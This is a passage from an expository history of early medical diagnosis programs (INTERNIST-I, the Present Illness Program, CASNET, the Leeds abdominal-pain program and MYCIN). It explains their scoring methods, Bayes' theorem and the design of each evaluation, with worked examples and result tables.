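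The knowledge base also held about 2,600 links between diseases, for example where one causes another. They joined at most about 2 percent of the possible pairs. The combinations that worried Lighthill were few, at least in this knowledge base, because most facts were unrelated. The program could also find the relevant facts directly, because the group had used a computer to convert the disease profiles into lists of every disease that could cause each finding.

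### Adding up the points

When a user entered a finding, the program retrieved that finding's list of diseases and made each one a hypothesis. It then scored every hypothesis by converting the three numbers into points.

| Value | Evoking strength, if the disease explains a finding the patient has | Frequency, if the patient lacks an expected finding | Import, if the disease leaves a finding unexplained |
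|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | 20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | 40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | 80 | −30 | −40 |

The points rise faster than the values, so one very specific finding outweighs many vague ones. Suppose a heavy drinker has jaundice, spider angiomata (small spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin) and Mallory bodies (clumps of protein in liver cells, visible under a microscope). The patient's appetite is normal, and alcoholic hepatitis can't explain one other finding, which has an import of 3. The program would score alcoholic hepatitis as follows.

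| Finding | Value in the knowledge base | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Spider angiomata | Evoking strength 2 | 10 |
| Chronic alcoholism | Evoking strength 2 | 10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | 4 |
| Mallory bodies | Evoking strength 3 | 20 |
| Loss of appetite, absent | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Unexplained finding | Import 3 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **19** |

If the patient had lost their appetite, the score would have been 35, because the program would have added one point instead of subtracting fifteen.

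The program also added points to a disease's score if the disease was linked to a diagnosis it had already made. The bonus was 20 points times the frequency given for the link. For example, alcoholic hepatitis often precedes a form of cirrhosis, and that link had a frequency of 3, so after diagnosing the hepatitis the program gave that cirrhosis 60 extra points.

### Diseases that compete and diseases that coexist

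The highest score is not enough to make a diagnosis, because a hospital patient often has several diseases at once. Two liver diseases that each explain the same jaundice are competing explanations, and a doctor will normally choose between them, but a liver disease and a lung disease may both be present. The program needed a way to identify which of its hypotheses were competing.

The group first hoped to use a hierarchy of diseases, with acute viral hepatitis, for example, listed under liver infections. This failed because many diseases belong in more than one place. Infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) affects both the liver and the lymph nodes, but a strict hierarchy would have to put it under one or the other.

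Pople and Myers solved the problem with a rule that does not use anatomy. Two diseases compete if one explains every finding in the patient that the other explains. Otherwise the patient may have both. Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine, spider angiomata and a sharp chest pain on breathing.

| Disease | Findings it explains | Findings it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic hepatitis | Jaundice, dark urine, spider angiomata | Chest pain |
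| Gallstone in the bile duct | Jaundice, dark urine | Spider angiomata, chest pain |
| Pleurisy | Chest pain | Jaundice, dark urine, spider angiomata |

Hepatitis leaves only the chest pain unexplained. The gallstone doesn't explain the chest pain either, so adding it to hepatitis would explain nothing new, and the program treats the two as competitors. Hepatitis and pleurisy leave different findings unexplained and together account for the whole case, so the program treats them as possible companions.

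The program grouped the leading disease with its competitors and tried to choose among them. If the leader had no competitor, the program accepted it at once. Otherwise it required a lead of at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points awarded for a finding that occurs in only one disease. In the worked example, alcoholic hepatitis had 19 points, so the program would have accepted it only if the nearest competitor had −71 or less. Only the difference between the scores mattered, which makes sense because a finding that neither disease explains lowers both scores equally.

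With a smaller lead, the program asked more questions. If the second disease was 46 to 89 points behind, it asked about findings with a high evoking strength for the leading disease, to confirm it. If five or more diseases were within 45 points of the top, it asked about findings that nearly all patients with those diseases have, since a few negative answers could eliminate several of them. If two to four diseases were that close, it chose questions to separate their scores as much as possible. It started with the patient's history and the physical examination, and asked for laboratory tests only when those questions ran out.

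In a session from May 1981, Miller and colleagues gave the program a case from 1969, a woman over 55 with 50 findings present and 15 recorded as absent. The program focused on two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. The hepatitis explained 24 of her findings, including jaundice and an enlarged spleen. The program temporarily set aside other findings, including a sharp chest pain and an enlarged thyroid gland. Its first question was about the fats in her blood, because the answer might distinguish the two liver diseases.

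After accepting a diagnosis, the program removed all the findings that the diagnosis explained and started again with the rest. It stopped when only findings of import 1 or 2 remained. If it ran out of useful questions without a clear winner, it printed the remaining candidates in order of score.

### What the one-at-a-time method cost

Five hundred diseases form more than 20 million groups of three. INTERNIST-I could diagnose a patient with three diseases without examining those groups because it looked for one disease at a time. But it did not evaluate the case as a whole. The links between diseases helped only after it had accepted a first diagnosis, and it could not withdraw a diagnosis that later evidence contradicted.

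The program also treated accepted diagnoses as explaining too many findings, because its profiles mixed the effects of a disease with conditions that make the disease more likely. In one patient it accepted a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that results from liver failure, and treated it as the explanation for a low level of potassium in the blood. Low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for another cause. It did not, because it had already marked the finding as explained.

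Overlapping findings distorted the scores too. Excess bilirubin, a yellow pigment that the liver normally removes, causes jaundice, darkens the urine and shows up in a urine test. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis these three findings are worth 4, 4 and 10 points, so the program could count largely the same fact three times, for a total of 18 points. The group proposed adding intermediate states, such as "abnormal bilirubin metabolism", between the findings and the diseases. A disease would then receive points for the state only once, however many findings indicated it.

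The program also could not represent when findings appeared or where they were in the body. Users entered every finding in a single list, with no record of which came first. In another case, the program could not distinguish whether a swollen pancreas or a swollen liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it wrongly diagnosed a liver tumour.

### The Present Illness Program

Stephen Pauker, Anthony Gorry, Jerome Kassirer and William Schwartz published the Present Illness Program in 1976. It too matched patients to stored descriptions of diseases, mainly kidney diseases, and it imitated how a doctor takes a history. The doctor hears a complaint, quickly thinks of a few possible explanations, and asks questions based on them.

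Certain findings triggered consideration of a disease. Others affected a disease's score only once it was under consideration, so a vague symptom did not trigger every disease that might cause it. The program judged each disease by how closely the patient fitted its description and how much of the case it explained.

Unlike INTERNIST-I, this program treated all diseases as competitors. Schwartz and colleagues attribute its poor performance when two diseases coexist to this, and Schwartz had no obvious motive to exaggerate the fault, since he helped to build the program. Suppose a patient has ten findings, six from a kidney disease and four from an unrelated liver disease. The correct diagnoses explain 60 and 40 percent of the case. A third disease that the patient does not have, but that loosely fits seven of the findings, explains 70 percent and has an advantage over both. Under INTERNIST-I's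 rule, the kidney disease and the liver disease would not compete, because each explains findings that the other does not.

Programs that matched patients to profiles had another weakness that better scoring could not remove. A profile is fixed, but the same disease can be mild or severe. It also looks different in its third week than in its first, and in a patient who has already been treated or has a second disease. Schwartz and colleagues cite acute glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidney's filters, as a disease that changes over time in a way these programs could not track.

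### CASNET's causal network

CASNET (causal-associational network) represented the course of a disease. Casimir Kulikowski and Sholom Weiss developed it at Rutgers University with an eye specialist, Aran Safir, to advise on glaucoma. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, usually because fluid pressure inside the eye is too high.

The network had three layers. At the bottom were observations, such as symptoms and measurements. In the middle were states of the eye that a doctor infers from them, with arrows from causes to effects, and at the top were the names of diseases. One chain in the middle layer runs like this:

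closed drainage angle → raised pressure → damage to the optic disc → loss of part of the visual field

The drainage angle, between the iris and the cornea, is where fluid leaves the eye. The optic disc is the visible end of the optic nerve.

The program first used the observations to assign a confidence to each state. It marked a state as confirmed if its confidence was above one threshold, denied if below another, and undetermined in between. It then looked for a path along the arrows that started from a state with no earlier cause and passed through confirmed states without meeting a denied one. The start of the path identified the kind of glaucoma, and the path's length showed how far the disease had progressed.

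If the program has confirmed a closed angle, raised pressure and damage to the disc, but a test finds the visual field intact, the path stops one step before the end. This indicates angle-closure glaucoma at a stage when treatment may still save the patient's sight. If a test a year later finds a gap in the visual field, the path grows by one step. INTERNIST-I would have received the same facts as a list without dates.

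The arrows also had numbers for how often one state leads to the next, which the program used to help choose tests. If raised pressure leads to disc damage in 40 percent of cases (an invented figure) and disc damage leads to visual loss in 60 percent, a patient known only to have raised pressure has a 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent chance of visual loss by this route. Once the doctor sees disc damage, the chance rises to 60 percent, and a visual field test becomes more worthwhile.

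A causal path also makes a better explanation than a score, because a doctor can check each step against what is known about the eye. MYCIN could display the rule that linked burns to *Pseudomonas* but not the reason for the link. CASNET reasoned with the causal links themselves.

The method depends on knowing the causes, and glaucoma suits it because the disease involves one organ and a fairly short chain of events. Researchers who extended causal reasoning to other diseases from the late 1970s on found that a program that examined every case in full causal detail, however simple the case, was impractically slow even on the fast computers of the 1980s. Patil's program for disorders of the body's salts and acids therefore started with simple associations and used deeper reasoning only when those failed. Causal detail was valuable in the harder cases. If a patient had lost some blood, but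 too little to explain a severe anaemia, such a program could look for a second source of bleeding or flag a possible laboratory error.

### Bayes' theorem at Leeds

At the University of Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues wrote a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain, for which a surgeon often has to decide within hours whether to operate. The program used *Bayes' theorem*, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, rather than rules, causal links or points. Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that it used facts from the patient's history and physical examination to calculate the probabilities of seven conditions, including appendicitis, pancreatitis and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause. Of the 304 patients the Leeds group studied in 1971, all but eight had one of the seven conditions.

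For a disease *D* and a set of symptoms *S*, Bayes' theorem is

P(D given S) = P(D) × P(S given D) / P(S)

P(D) is the *prior probability*, the share of all patients who have the disease, regardless of their symptoms. P(S given D) is the share of patients with the disease who have the symptoms, and P(S) is the share of all patients who have them. A disease is probable if, compared with the other diseases, it is common and often produces the patient's symptoms.

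Suppose a hospital has records of 300 patients who had either appendicitis or non-specific pain, and has counted how many had each of two symptoms. The numbers are invented, but the ratio of the two conditions is not far from the one at Leeds.

| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 200 |
| Pain has moved to the lower right | 70% | 20% |
| Loss of appetite | 80% | 40% |
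| Expected number with both symptoms | 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 | 200 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 16 |

A new patient has both symptoms. The table gives an expected 72 past patients with both, 56 of whom had appendicitis, so the probability of appendicitis is 56/72, or 78 percent. Before the symptoms are considered, it is 33 percent. Absent symptoms also change the probability. If the pain has moved but the patient is hungry, the expected numbers are 100 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 with appendicitis and 200 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 24 without it, and the probability falls to 37 percent.

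Multiplying 0.7 by 0.8 is valid only if the two symptoms are independent among patients with the same disease. Among patients with appendicitis, those whose pain has moved must be just as likely to have lost their appetite as those whose pain has not. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, call the model that assumes this independence "Simple Bayes" and write that most methods of computer diagnosis used it.

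The assumption is often false. Suppose nausea occurs in exactly the patients who have lost their appetite. Nausea then adds no information, and the correct probability is still 78 percent. But a program that treats it as independent multiplies by 0.8 and 0.4 again, gets 44.8 and 6.4, and reports 87.5 percent. INTERNIST-I made the same double-counting error when it counted 18 points for one excess of bilirubin. Here the error exaggerates the probability without changing which disease comes first, but enough overlapping symptoms could also change the order.

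The assumption is useful because it makes the counting feasible. Twenty symptoms that may each be present or absent form 2^20 combinations, or more than a million, and no hospital has enough patients to count how often each one occurs. If it assumes independence, the program needs only twenty frequencies for each disease. Gammerman and Thatcher later worked from hospital records of abdominal pain without assuming independence, so the assumption was convenient but not essential to using Bayes' theorem.

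### Points and probabilities

A system that adds points, as INTERNIST-I did, could give exactly the same answers as Simple Bayes if its points came from the right frequencies. Pain that moves is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain, and loss of appetite is twice as common, so together they multiply the odds of appendicitis by 7. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each symptom could have a fixed number of points.

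INTERNIST-I's points did not, mainly because of the evoking strength. It measures how likely a disease is once a doctor has seen the finding, so it already includes how common the disease is. The Leeds program counted this once, in the prior probability, but INTERNIST-I counted it again with every finding.

If two diseases produce the same findings equally often, but one is ten times as common as the other, Bayes' theorem gives the more common disease a probability of 10/11, or 91 percent, however many of those findings the patient has. In INTERNIST-I, the more common disease might have an evoking strength of 4 for each finding and the rarer one a strength of 1. The common disease then gains 36 points on the rare one with every finding. After three findings, it leads by 108 points, enough for the program to accept it, even though the second and third findings favoured neither disease. Miller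 and colleagues noticed this effect in practice and wrote that overlapping findings made the program favour the most common explanation too strongly.

### Counted frequencies against doctors' estimates

The Leeds program needed frequencies from real patients, which were slow to collect. Several researchers at the time argued that experienced doctors could estimate them instead, which would make large surveys unnecessary. INTERNIST-I and MYCIN relied on expert judgment for their numbers.

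The Leeds group tested this idea in 1972 on 472 patients with abdominal pain. They ran the same program with two sets of numbers, one counted from earlier patients and the other estimated by clinicians. According to Hasman, the program performed significantly worse with the estimates, and the group concluded that large surveys were still necessary.

In the example above, suppose a surgeon remembers the textbook picture of appendicitis and estimates that the pain moves in 90 percent of appendicitis patients and 5 percent of the others, when the true figures are 70 and 20. The expected numbers of patients with both symptoms then become 72 with appendicitis and 4 without, so the program reports a 95 percent chance of appendicitis when the correct figure is 78 percent.

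The experiment is good evidence because only the numbers changed. It does not show that estimates make every kind of program perform badly. MYCIN's choice of drugs depended little on the exact certainty factors, whereas the abdominal pain program's output was the diagnosis itself. The counted frequencies also had an advantage because they came from the kind of patients on whom the group tested the program.

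Counting also requires doctors to mean the same thing by the same word. The Leeds group checked how consistently clinicians interpreted each item, dropped the items they disagreed on, and defined the rest precisely. Hasman adds that many researchers of the period tried other statistical methods, and that the choice of method mattered less than the relevance of the data.

The counts did not necessarily hold elsewhere. If family doctors near another hospital send in more patients with minor pain, there might be 800 non-specific cases for every 100 of appendicitis. With the same symptom frequencies in each disease, the same two symptoms would then be expected in 56 patients with appendicitis and 64 with non-specific pain, and the probability of appendicitis would be 47 percent instead of 78. Doctors in other hospitals also interpreted some of the terms differently, so the program could be dangerous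 until they were trained. Its use did spread, and *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a study in eight centres.

### The designs compared

The table includes MYCIN for comparison.

| Program | Source of the numbers | Breadth | Explanation | Several diseases at once | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Physicians' judgment | Two kinds of serious infection | Displayed the rules it had used | Weighed each organism separately and could treat several | Expected the facts to be available at one time |
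| INTERNIST-I | Judgment, after a review of the literature | Over 500 diseases | Showed which findings it was considering, but not why they fitted | Diagnosed them one after another | Not represented |
| Present Illness Program | Physicians' judgment | Mainly kidney disease | Weak | Treated all diseases as competitors | Not represented |
| CASNET | Eye specialists' judgment | Glaucoma | Could trace a path from cause to effect | Could follow more than one causal path | Followed the stages of the disease |
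| Leeds program | Counts from real patients | Seven causes of abdominal pain | Gave probabilities without causes | Assumed that each patient had one condition | Used the findings from one examination |

No design did well on every criterion. The Leeds group could count its frequencies because abdominal pain is common, the list of causes is short and an operation often reveals the correct diagnosis. A similar survey for INTERNIST-I's 500 diseases would have needed enough patients with each disease, including the rare ones, so judgment was the only practical source of numbers for a program that broad.

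When the Leeds group widened its program to cover other conditions, including gynaecological disorders and dyspepsia (indigestion), its performance fell. De Dombal concluded that a medical program should keep to a single area of medicine and, where possible, a single clinical problem. Myers and Pople had taken the opposite approach. They wanted a program that could help earlier, because a doctor who already knows that the problem is one of seven causes of abdominal pain has done part of the diagnosis.

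## How well the diagnosis programs performed in tests

Formal tests compared MYCIN, INTERNIST-I and the Leeds program with doctors. Summaries of the results often credit a program with *expert-level performance*, meaning that it scores within the range of specialists on the same cases under the same scoring. It also matters what the scoring measures, which for a medical program could be at least three things. *Agreement* is how often specialists accept the program's advice. *Correctness* is how often its answer matches what doctors later establish by operating, growing the organism or performing an autopsy. *Benefit* is whether patients do better when their doctors use the program.

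A program can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose it recommends drugs against the four organisms most likely to be causing a patient's meningitis, as every specialist would have. Two days later the laboratory grows a fifth organism, so rare that nobody had considered it. The program agreed with the experts but did not identify the organism responsible, and the patient may recover or die whether or not the program was right.

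MYCIN's builders chose to judge the program by its agreement with experts rather than by what happened to patients. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the project's account of its own tests, counts the program as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if they all turned out to be wrong. The builders pointed out that some patients die despite the best available treatment and others improve on the wrong drug. This is a good reason not to judge a single decision by its outcome, but a weaker one for ignoring outcomes altogether, because luck tends to even out over hundreds of patients.

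### MYCIN's first two evaluations

By 1973 the MYCIN group had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia through the program and revised the rules whenever something went wrong. The group's physicians were increasingly impressed, but the group did not want to rely on anecdotes, which critics had faulted both AI and medical computing for doing.

Shortliffe ran a first evaluation for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious disease specialists at Stanford each tried the program on one case and then read printouts of its questions and advice for 14 more. They approved of just under 75 percent of its advice. The specialists complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a list of questions and answers. They also knew they were judging a computer, and seemed to be stricter with it than they would have been with a human consultant. Critics added that the judges should not all come from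 the hospital where the program was developed, because prescribing habits and drug resistance differ between regions.

The group tried to fix these problems in a second evaluation in the mid-1970s. It recruited five specialists from Stanford and five from elsewhere, paid them a small fee, and gave them copies of 15 patients' charts up to the time of the treatment decision. Some took more than a year to return their forms. The specialists still knew the advice came from a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Although the group had improved the rules considerably since the first evaluation, approval was again about 75 percent.

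The group had wanted a score of at least 90 percent before letting doctors use the program on patients. But it did not know whether specialists could score that high, because neither evaluation had included them. Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, used the term "superhuman human" fallacy for the common error of holding a program to a standard that real experts do not meet. To find out whether 75 percent was a poor score or close to the best possible, the group had to put doctors through the same evaluation without telling the judges which advice came from the program.

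### The meningitis study

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) reported this third evaluation in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital. The selection had to include one to three viral cases and at least one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. The researchers prepared a detailed summary of each patient's history, examination, laboratory results and course of illness before treatment.

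Ten prescribers then chose drugs for each patient, before anyone had identified the organism. One was MYCIN, and eight were people: seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Five of the doctors were faculty members in infectious diseases, one was a fellow (a doctor completing training in that specialty) and one was a resident (a doctor in more general hospital training). These eight worked from the same summaries as MYCIN, with no time limit and any reference books they wanted. The tenth prescription was the treatment the patient had actually received at the county hospital.

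Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the prescriptions. The researchers gave them the ten prescriptions for each case in random order and a standard format, and did not tell them that one prescriber was a program. Each evaluator first wrote down their own choice of treatment, then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The researchers counted the first two ratings as acceptable, so with eight evaluators and ten cases each prescriber could score up to 80.

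| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment failed to cover a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
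| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent. In the three cases where MYCIN's treatment did not get approval from a majority of the evaluators, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these cases, four evaluators also chose penicillin alone and the other four wanted to add a second drug. In the other two, most evaluators preferred a combination of two drugs. MYCIN's treatment covered the organism in all three cases, so the disagreement was about how much extra protection a patient needs while the diagnosis is uncertain.

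Two incorrect versions of MYCIN's score are in circulation. Lecture notes from the University of St Andrews' *Case Study* give it as 65 out of a maximum of 80, which would be 81 percent. The other scores in the notes, such as 60 for the fellow and 30 for the student, show that these figures are percentages mislabeled as points out of 80. Other accounts say that MYCIN proposed acceptable treatment in about 69 percent of cases. That figure is not in the study, where 65 percent of all ratings of MYCIN's treatment were favorable and a majority of evaluators accepted its treatment in 70 percent of cases. A later analysis of the same data includes an average of 69.9 percent, but this was the evaluators' score when they were judged against one another. It may be the source of the mistake.

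### Was MYCIN better than the doctors?

MYCIN had the highest score, but the results do not support the general conclusion, drawn by many later writers, that it outperformed physicians. For example, *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality*, a review of computer tools for prescribing antibiotics, credits it with "superior performance compared to physicians" in tests.

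The best faculty member was only two ratings behind MYCIN, and the ratings were too unreliable for a gap of two to mean much. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, checked all 800 ratings for contradictions. He found 15 in which an evaluator rejected a treatment identical to their own choice, and 22 in which an evaluator rated identical treatments for the same patient differently. These 37 contradictions average 3.7 for each prescriber. Some evaluators had probably taken the doses into account, although they had been instructed to judge only the choice of drugs.

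Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers (F = 3.29, p < 0.01). This means only that the ten were probably not all equally good, and the student's low score accounts for about half of the variation between them. The study compared individual prescribers using Tukey's range test, which allows for the large number of possible pairs. Based on the published scores and F value, two prescribers would have to differ by about 22 ratings to pass that test at the usual 5 percent level. MYCIN was 28 ratings ahead of the student, but no more than 18 ahead of any faculty member.

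The evaluators also often disagreed with one another. Two of them, chosen at random, gave the same verdict on a prescription only 59.1 percent of the time. They accepted 53.5 percent of all prescriptions, so guessing at that rate would have produced agreement about half the time (0.535² + 0.465² = 0.50). For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither verdict had a two-thirds majority. Disagreement on this scale pushes everyone's score toward the middle and makes good prescribers hard to distinguish from average ones. Letsinger considered explanations such as a few controversial cases, differences in strictness and rival schools of thought, but none accounted for much of the disagreement.

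He also found that four of the eight evaluators, who were specialists from outside Stanford, scored higher than MYCIN when he treated them as prescribers. Of his findings, this one fits least well with the claim that MYCIN was better than doctors, which rested on the same data, where MYCIN scored higher than five Stanford specialists. He could score the evaluators because their own choices usually matched one of the ten prescriptions, so he could look up how the other seven had rated each choice. The evaluators may have had an unfair advantage, because nothing prevented them from reading the ten prescriptions before writing down their own.

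Judging the prescriptions by whether they covered the organism gives a different ranking. MYCIN's did in all ten cases, but so did those of the treating doctors and three of the five faculty members, including faculty member 5, whose prescriptions the evaluators liked least of all the specialists'. This standard is not sufficient, because a doctor could meet it by giving every patient several powerful drugs. The treating doctors came close to doing this. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN and the three faculty members were more selective.

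The human prescriptions failed to cover the organism seven times, including five times in a single case of tuberculous meningitis. In the other nine cases, with nine human prescriptions each, there were two failures in 81 prescriptions. A clue to tuberculosis was that the patient had had headaches and other symptoms for a week before coming to hospital, and MYCIN's rules checked for that. Yu and colleagues reasonably argue that a program never forgets a rare disease once it has rules for it, but one case is very little evidence of how often this advantage would matter.

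The cases were also unusual because a physician had selected them for difficulty and variety. Six of the ten patients had no visible organisms in their spinal fluid, so the prescribers had to rely on other evidence. The scores therefore cannot be read as success rates for ordinary patients. Yu and colleagues expected that the evaluators would have agreed more on routine cases. They acknowledged that ten cases was a small number, but said the evaluators did not have time for more. They also cited informal trials on several hundred other cases, but these had no comparable blinded judging.

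All the Stanford prescribers worked from written summaries, which put MYCIN on equal terms with them but left out the work of examining the patient. For example, somebody at the bedside had already noticed and recorded the purple skin spots that were an important sign of one patient's infection. MYCIN would have treated that infection even without the spots, because of the patient's age and spinal fluid. But the study could not show how the program would perform if the doctor using it had missed several findings or described them badly.

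The evaluators rated only MYCIN's choice of drugs. MYCIN could often recommend the same drugs after reaching a different list of organisms, as it did when Clancey and Cooper rounded its certainty factors. A good score therefore does not show that its diagnoses were equally good. Chandrasekaran recommended checking a program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer, partly to judge whether its method would work in a larger subject.

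The study does support the narrower claim that, given written summaries of difficult meningitis cases, MYCIN chose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists, three of whom were qualified to be evaluators themselves. Researchers still use agreement with specialists as a measure, for instance in *Comparison of OneChoice AI-based clinical decision support recommendations with infectious disease specialists*. The review of antibiotic tools has much weaker support for its claim that MYCIN reduced unnecessary antibiotic use. In the meningitis study, MYCIN prescribed fewer drugs than the treating doctors, but only on paper, after the patients had already been treated.

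### INTERNIST-I on 19 published cases

The Pittsburgh group tested whether INTERNIST-I's diagnoses were correct by using clinicopathological cases. These are published accounts of hard-to-diagnose patients whose true diagnosis is known from tissue examined after an operation or death. The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly prints such cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. In each one, an experienced physician, called the *discussant*, reads the record and argues for a diagnosis before the pathologist reveals the answer.

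Miller and colleagues tested the program on cases from 1969, a year they had not used in developing it. They gave it only the findings available to the discussant and did not change the knowledge base during the test. They kept 19 of the year's first 42 cases, those in which the program had a profile for every major disease. The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

A diagnosis could be definitive or tentative, and a tentative one counted as correct if the right disease was first on the list of remaining possibilities. The table compares the program with the discussants and with the hospital clinicians who had looked after the patients.

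| | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| **Correct, out of 43** | **25 (58%)** | **28 (65%)** | **35 (81%)** |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program performed almost as well as the hospital clinicians but much worse than the discussants. It made 22 definitive diagnoses, of which 17 (77 percent) were correct, while the discussants made 40, of which 29 (73 percent) were correct. Its definitive diagnoses were therefore about as reliable as theirs, but it left many more diseases undiagnosed. The clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed, and the discussant also made an error in four of the five cases where the program's definitive diagnosis was wrong.

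The selection of cases favoured the program. Miller and colleagues argued that a case with a disease missing from the knowledge base would not be a fair test, which is true if the purpose is to study the method. But a doctor using the program would not know in advance which patients to exclude. Since the profiles covered an estimated 70 to 75 percent of major diagnoses, a program that got 58 percent of those right and missed all the others would score between 41 and 44 percent. Project members had also read the final diagnoses when they selected the cases, so hindsight could have affected how they described the findings in the program's fixed vocabulary, although there is no evidence that it did.

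The group also examined the errors individually. The most common fault was attributing too many findings to a diagnosis the program had accepted, which happened six times, including in the patient with low potassium. This fault required a different design, unlike simple omissions, which better profiles could fix.

Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use. They added that published cases of this kind could not validate a program for that purpose, however well it performed. Validation would require a trial on new patients that compared the program's accuracy, cost and danger to patients with those of clinicians. They still thought the program had done remarkably well for one with such simple scoring. That is fair, given that it had over 500 diseases to choose from and most patients had more than one.

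### The Leeds comparison of 1971

The Leeds group completed a test on new patients before the first article on MYCIN appeared. Between January and December 1971, it followed emergency admissions for abdominal pain to one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. It tried to include every patient whose pain had begun within the past week and left out only a few, such as a two-week-old baby and an unconscious patient who could not give a medical history. The test included 304 patients, and the group published the results in 1972.

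For each patient, the researchers entered the findings that the registrar, a middle-ranking surgeon, had obtained on first seeing the patient. The program calculated its probabilities before anyone knew the final diagnosis. The researchers also recorded the surgeons' own diagnoses, and did not show them the program's in case it influenced their decisions. In most cases an operation later revealed the correct diagnosis.

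| Source of the diagnosis | Patients | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| House surgeon (the most junior) | 266 | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 304 | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 304 | 79.6% |
| Program | 304 | 91.8% |

The program made 25 errors and the senior clinicians made 62. If both had the same underlying error rate, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 such comparisons. The comparison also somewhat favored the senior clinicians, who often saw a patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The program had only the early findings. Its lead over the registrars, who worked from the same findings, was wider.

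Ten of the 25 errors involved patients the program could not have diagnosed. Eight had conditions outside its list of seven, and for the other two the clinicians could not agree on what findings to enter. The group noted that without these ten, the program's accuracy would have been 94.9 percent (279 of 294), but rejected this figure as unrealistic because a surgeon cannot know beforehand that a patient has one of the seven conditions. The Pittsburgh group, by contrast, excluded 23 of 42 cases from its test of INTERNIST-I.

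This design gives the Leeds result several advantages over the other two. The test covered almost every eligible patient, so the score can be used to estimate how the program would perform in that unit, and 304 patients are enough to measure a difference of 12 percentage points. An operation also settles a diagnosis more firmly than a vote among specialists who agree 59 percent of the time. Hasman observes that this standard was available because the researchers chose abdominal pain, so the advantage comes from the subject as much as from their method. There is no such standard for choosing an antibiotic, because several treatments may be acceptable.

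The senior clinicians made 37 more errors than the program, and more than half of that difference came from diagnosing appendicitis in patients who had only non-specific pain. The clinicians did this in 27 patients and the program in six. Caution alone does not fully explain why. Surgeons have good reason to lean toward appendicitis in doubtful cases, since an inflamed appendix can burst if they wait, but leaning that way should also have helped them catch more of the real cases than the program did. They identified 75 of the 85 patients with appendicitis, and the program identified 84.

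The result has limits. Nearly half of the patients (149 of 304) had non-specific pain, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right 49 percent of the time. Many of these patients received that final diagnosis because they recovered without an operation, so the group could have included mild cases of appendicitis that settled by themselves. All the patients came from one unit, and the researchers who built the program also ran the test.

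This test also measured correctness, and the benefit could only be estimated. The group calculated that surgeons who always followed the program's advice would have performed six unnecessary operations for suspected appendicitis, compared with the twenty or more that took place. They would not have delayed surgery for any patient with appendicitis, whereas six such patients actually waited more than eight hours. These estimates assume that surgeons would accept the advice. They also leave out an effect that Hasman describes. Filling in the program's structured form seemed by itself to improve doctors' diagnoses, probably because it led them to collect more of the relevant facts. A trial of benefit would therefore have to separate the effect of the form from that of the calculation.

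## Why MYCIN and INTERNIST-I did not enter medical practice

After the meningitis study, the next step was to let doctors use MYCIN on their own patients. The Stanford group had intended from the beginning to run such a test on hospital wards, but it never did, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. In late 1978 MYCIN became a static program, kept on the SUMEX computer for demonstrations and student projects. INTERNIST-I did not enter medical practice either.

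*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why MYCIN's builders did not attempt a clinical test. The program was fully operational, and a test would have taken relatively little extra effort, but they "knew the program was likely to be unacceptable" for mundane reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. Nobody offered MYCIN to doctors for routine work, so doctors never rejected it. Most of the evidence about why it was not used consists of the builders' reasons for predicting rejection. They had watched physicians try the program for years, so their prediction deserves some weight, but a failed trial would have been better evidence.

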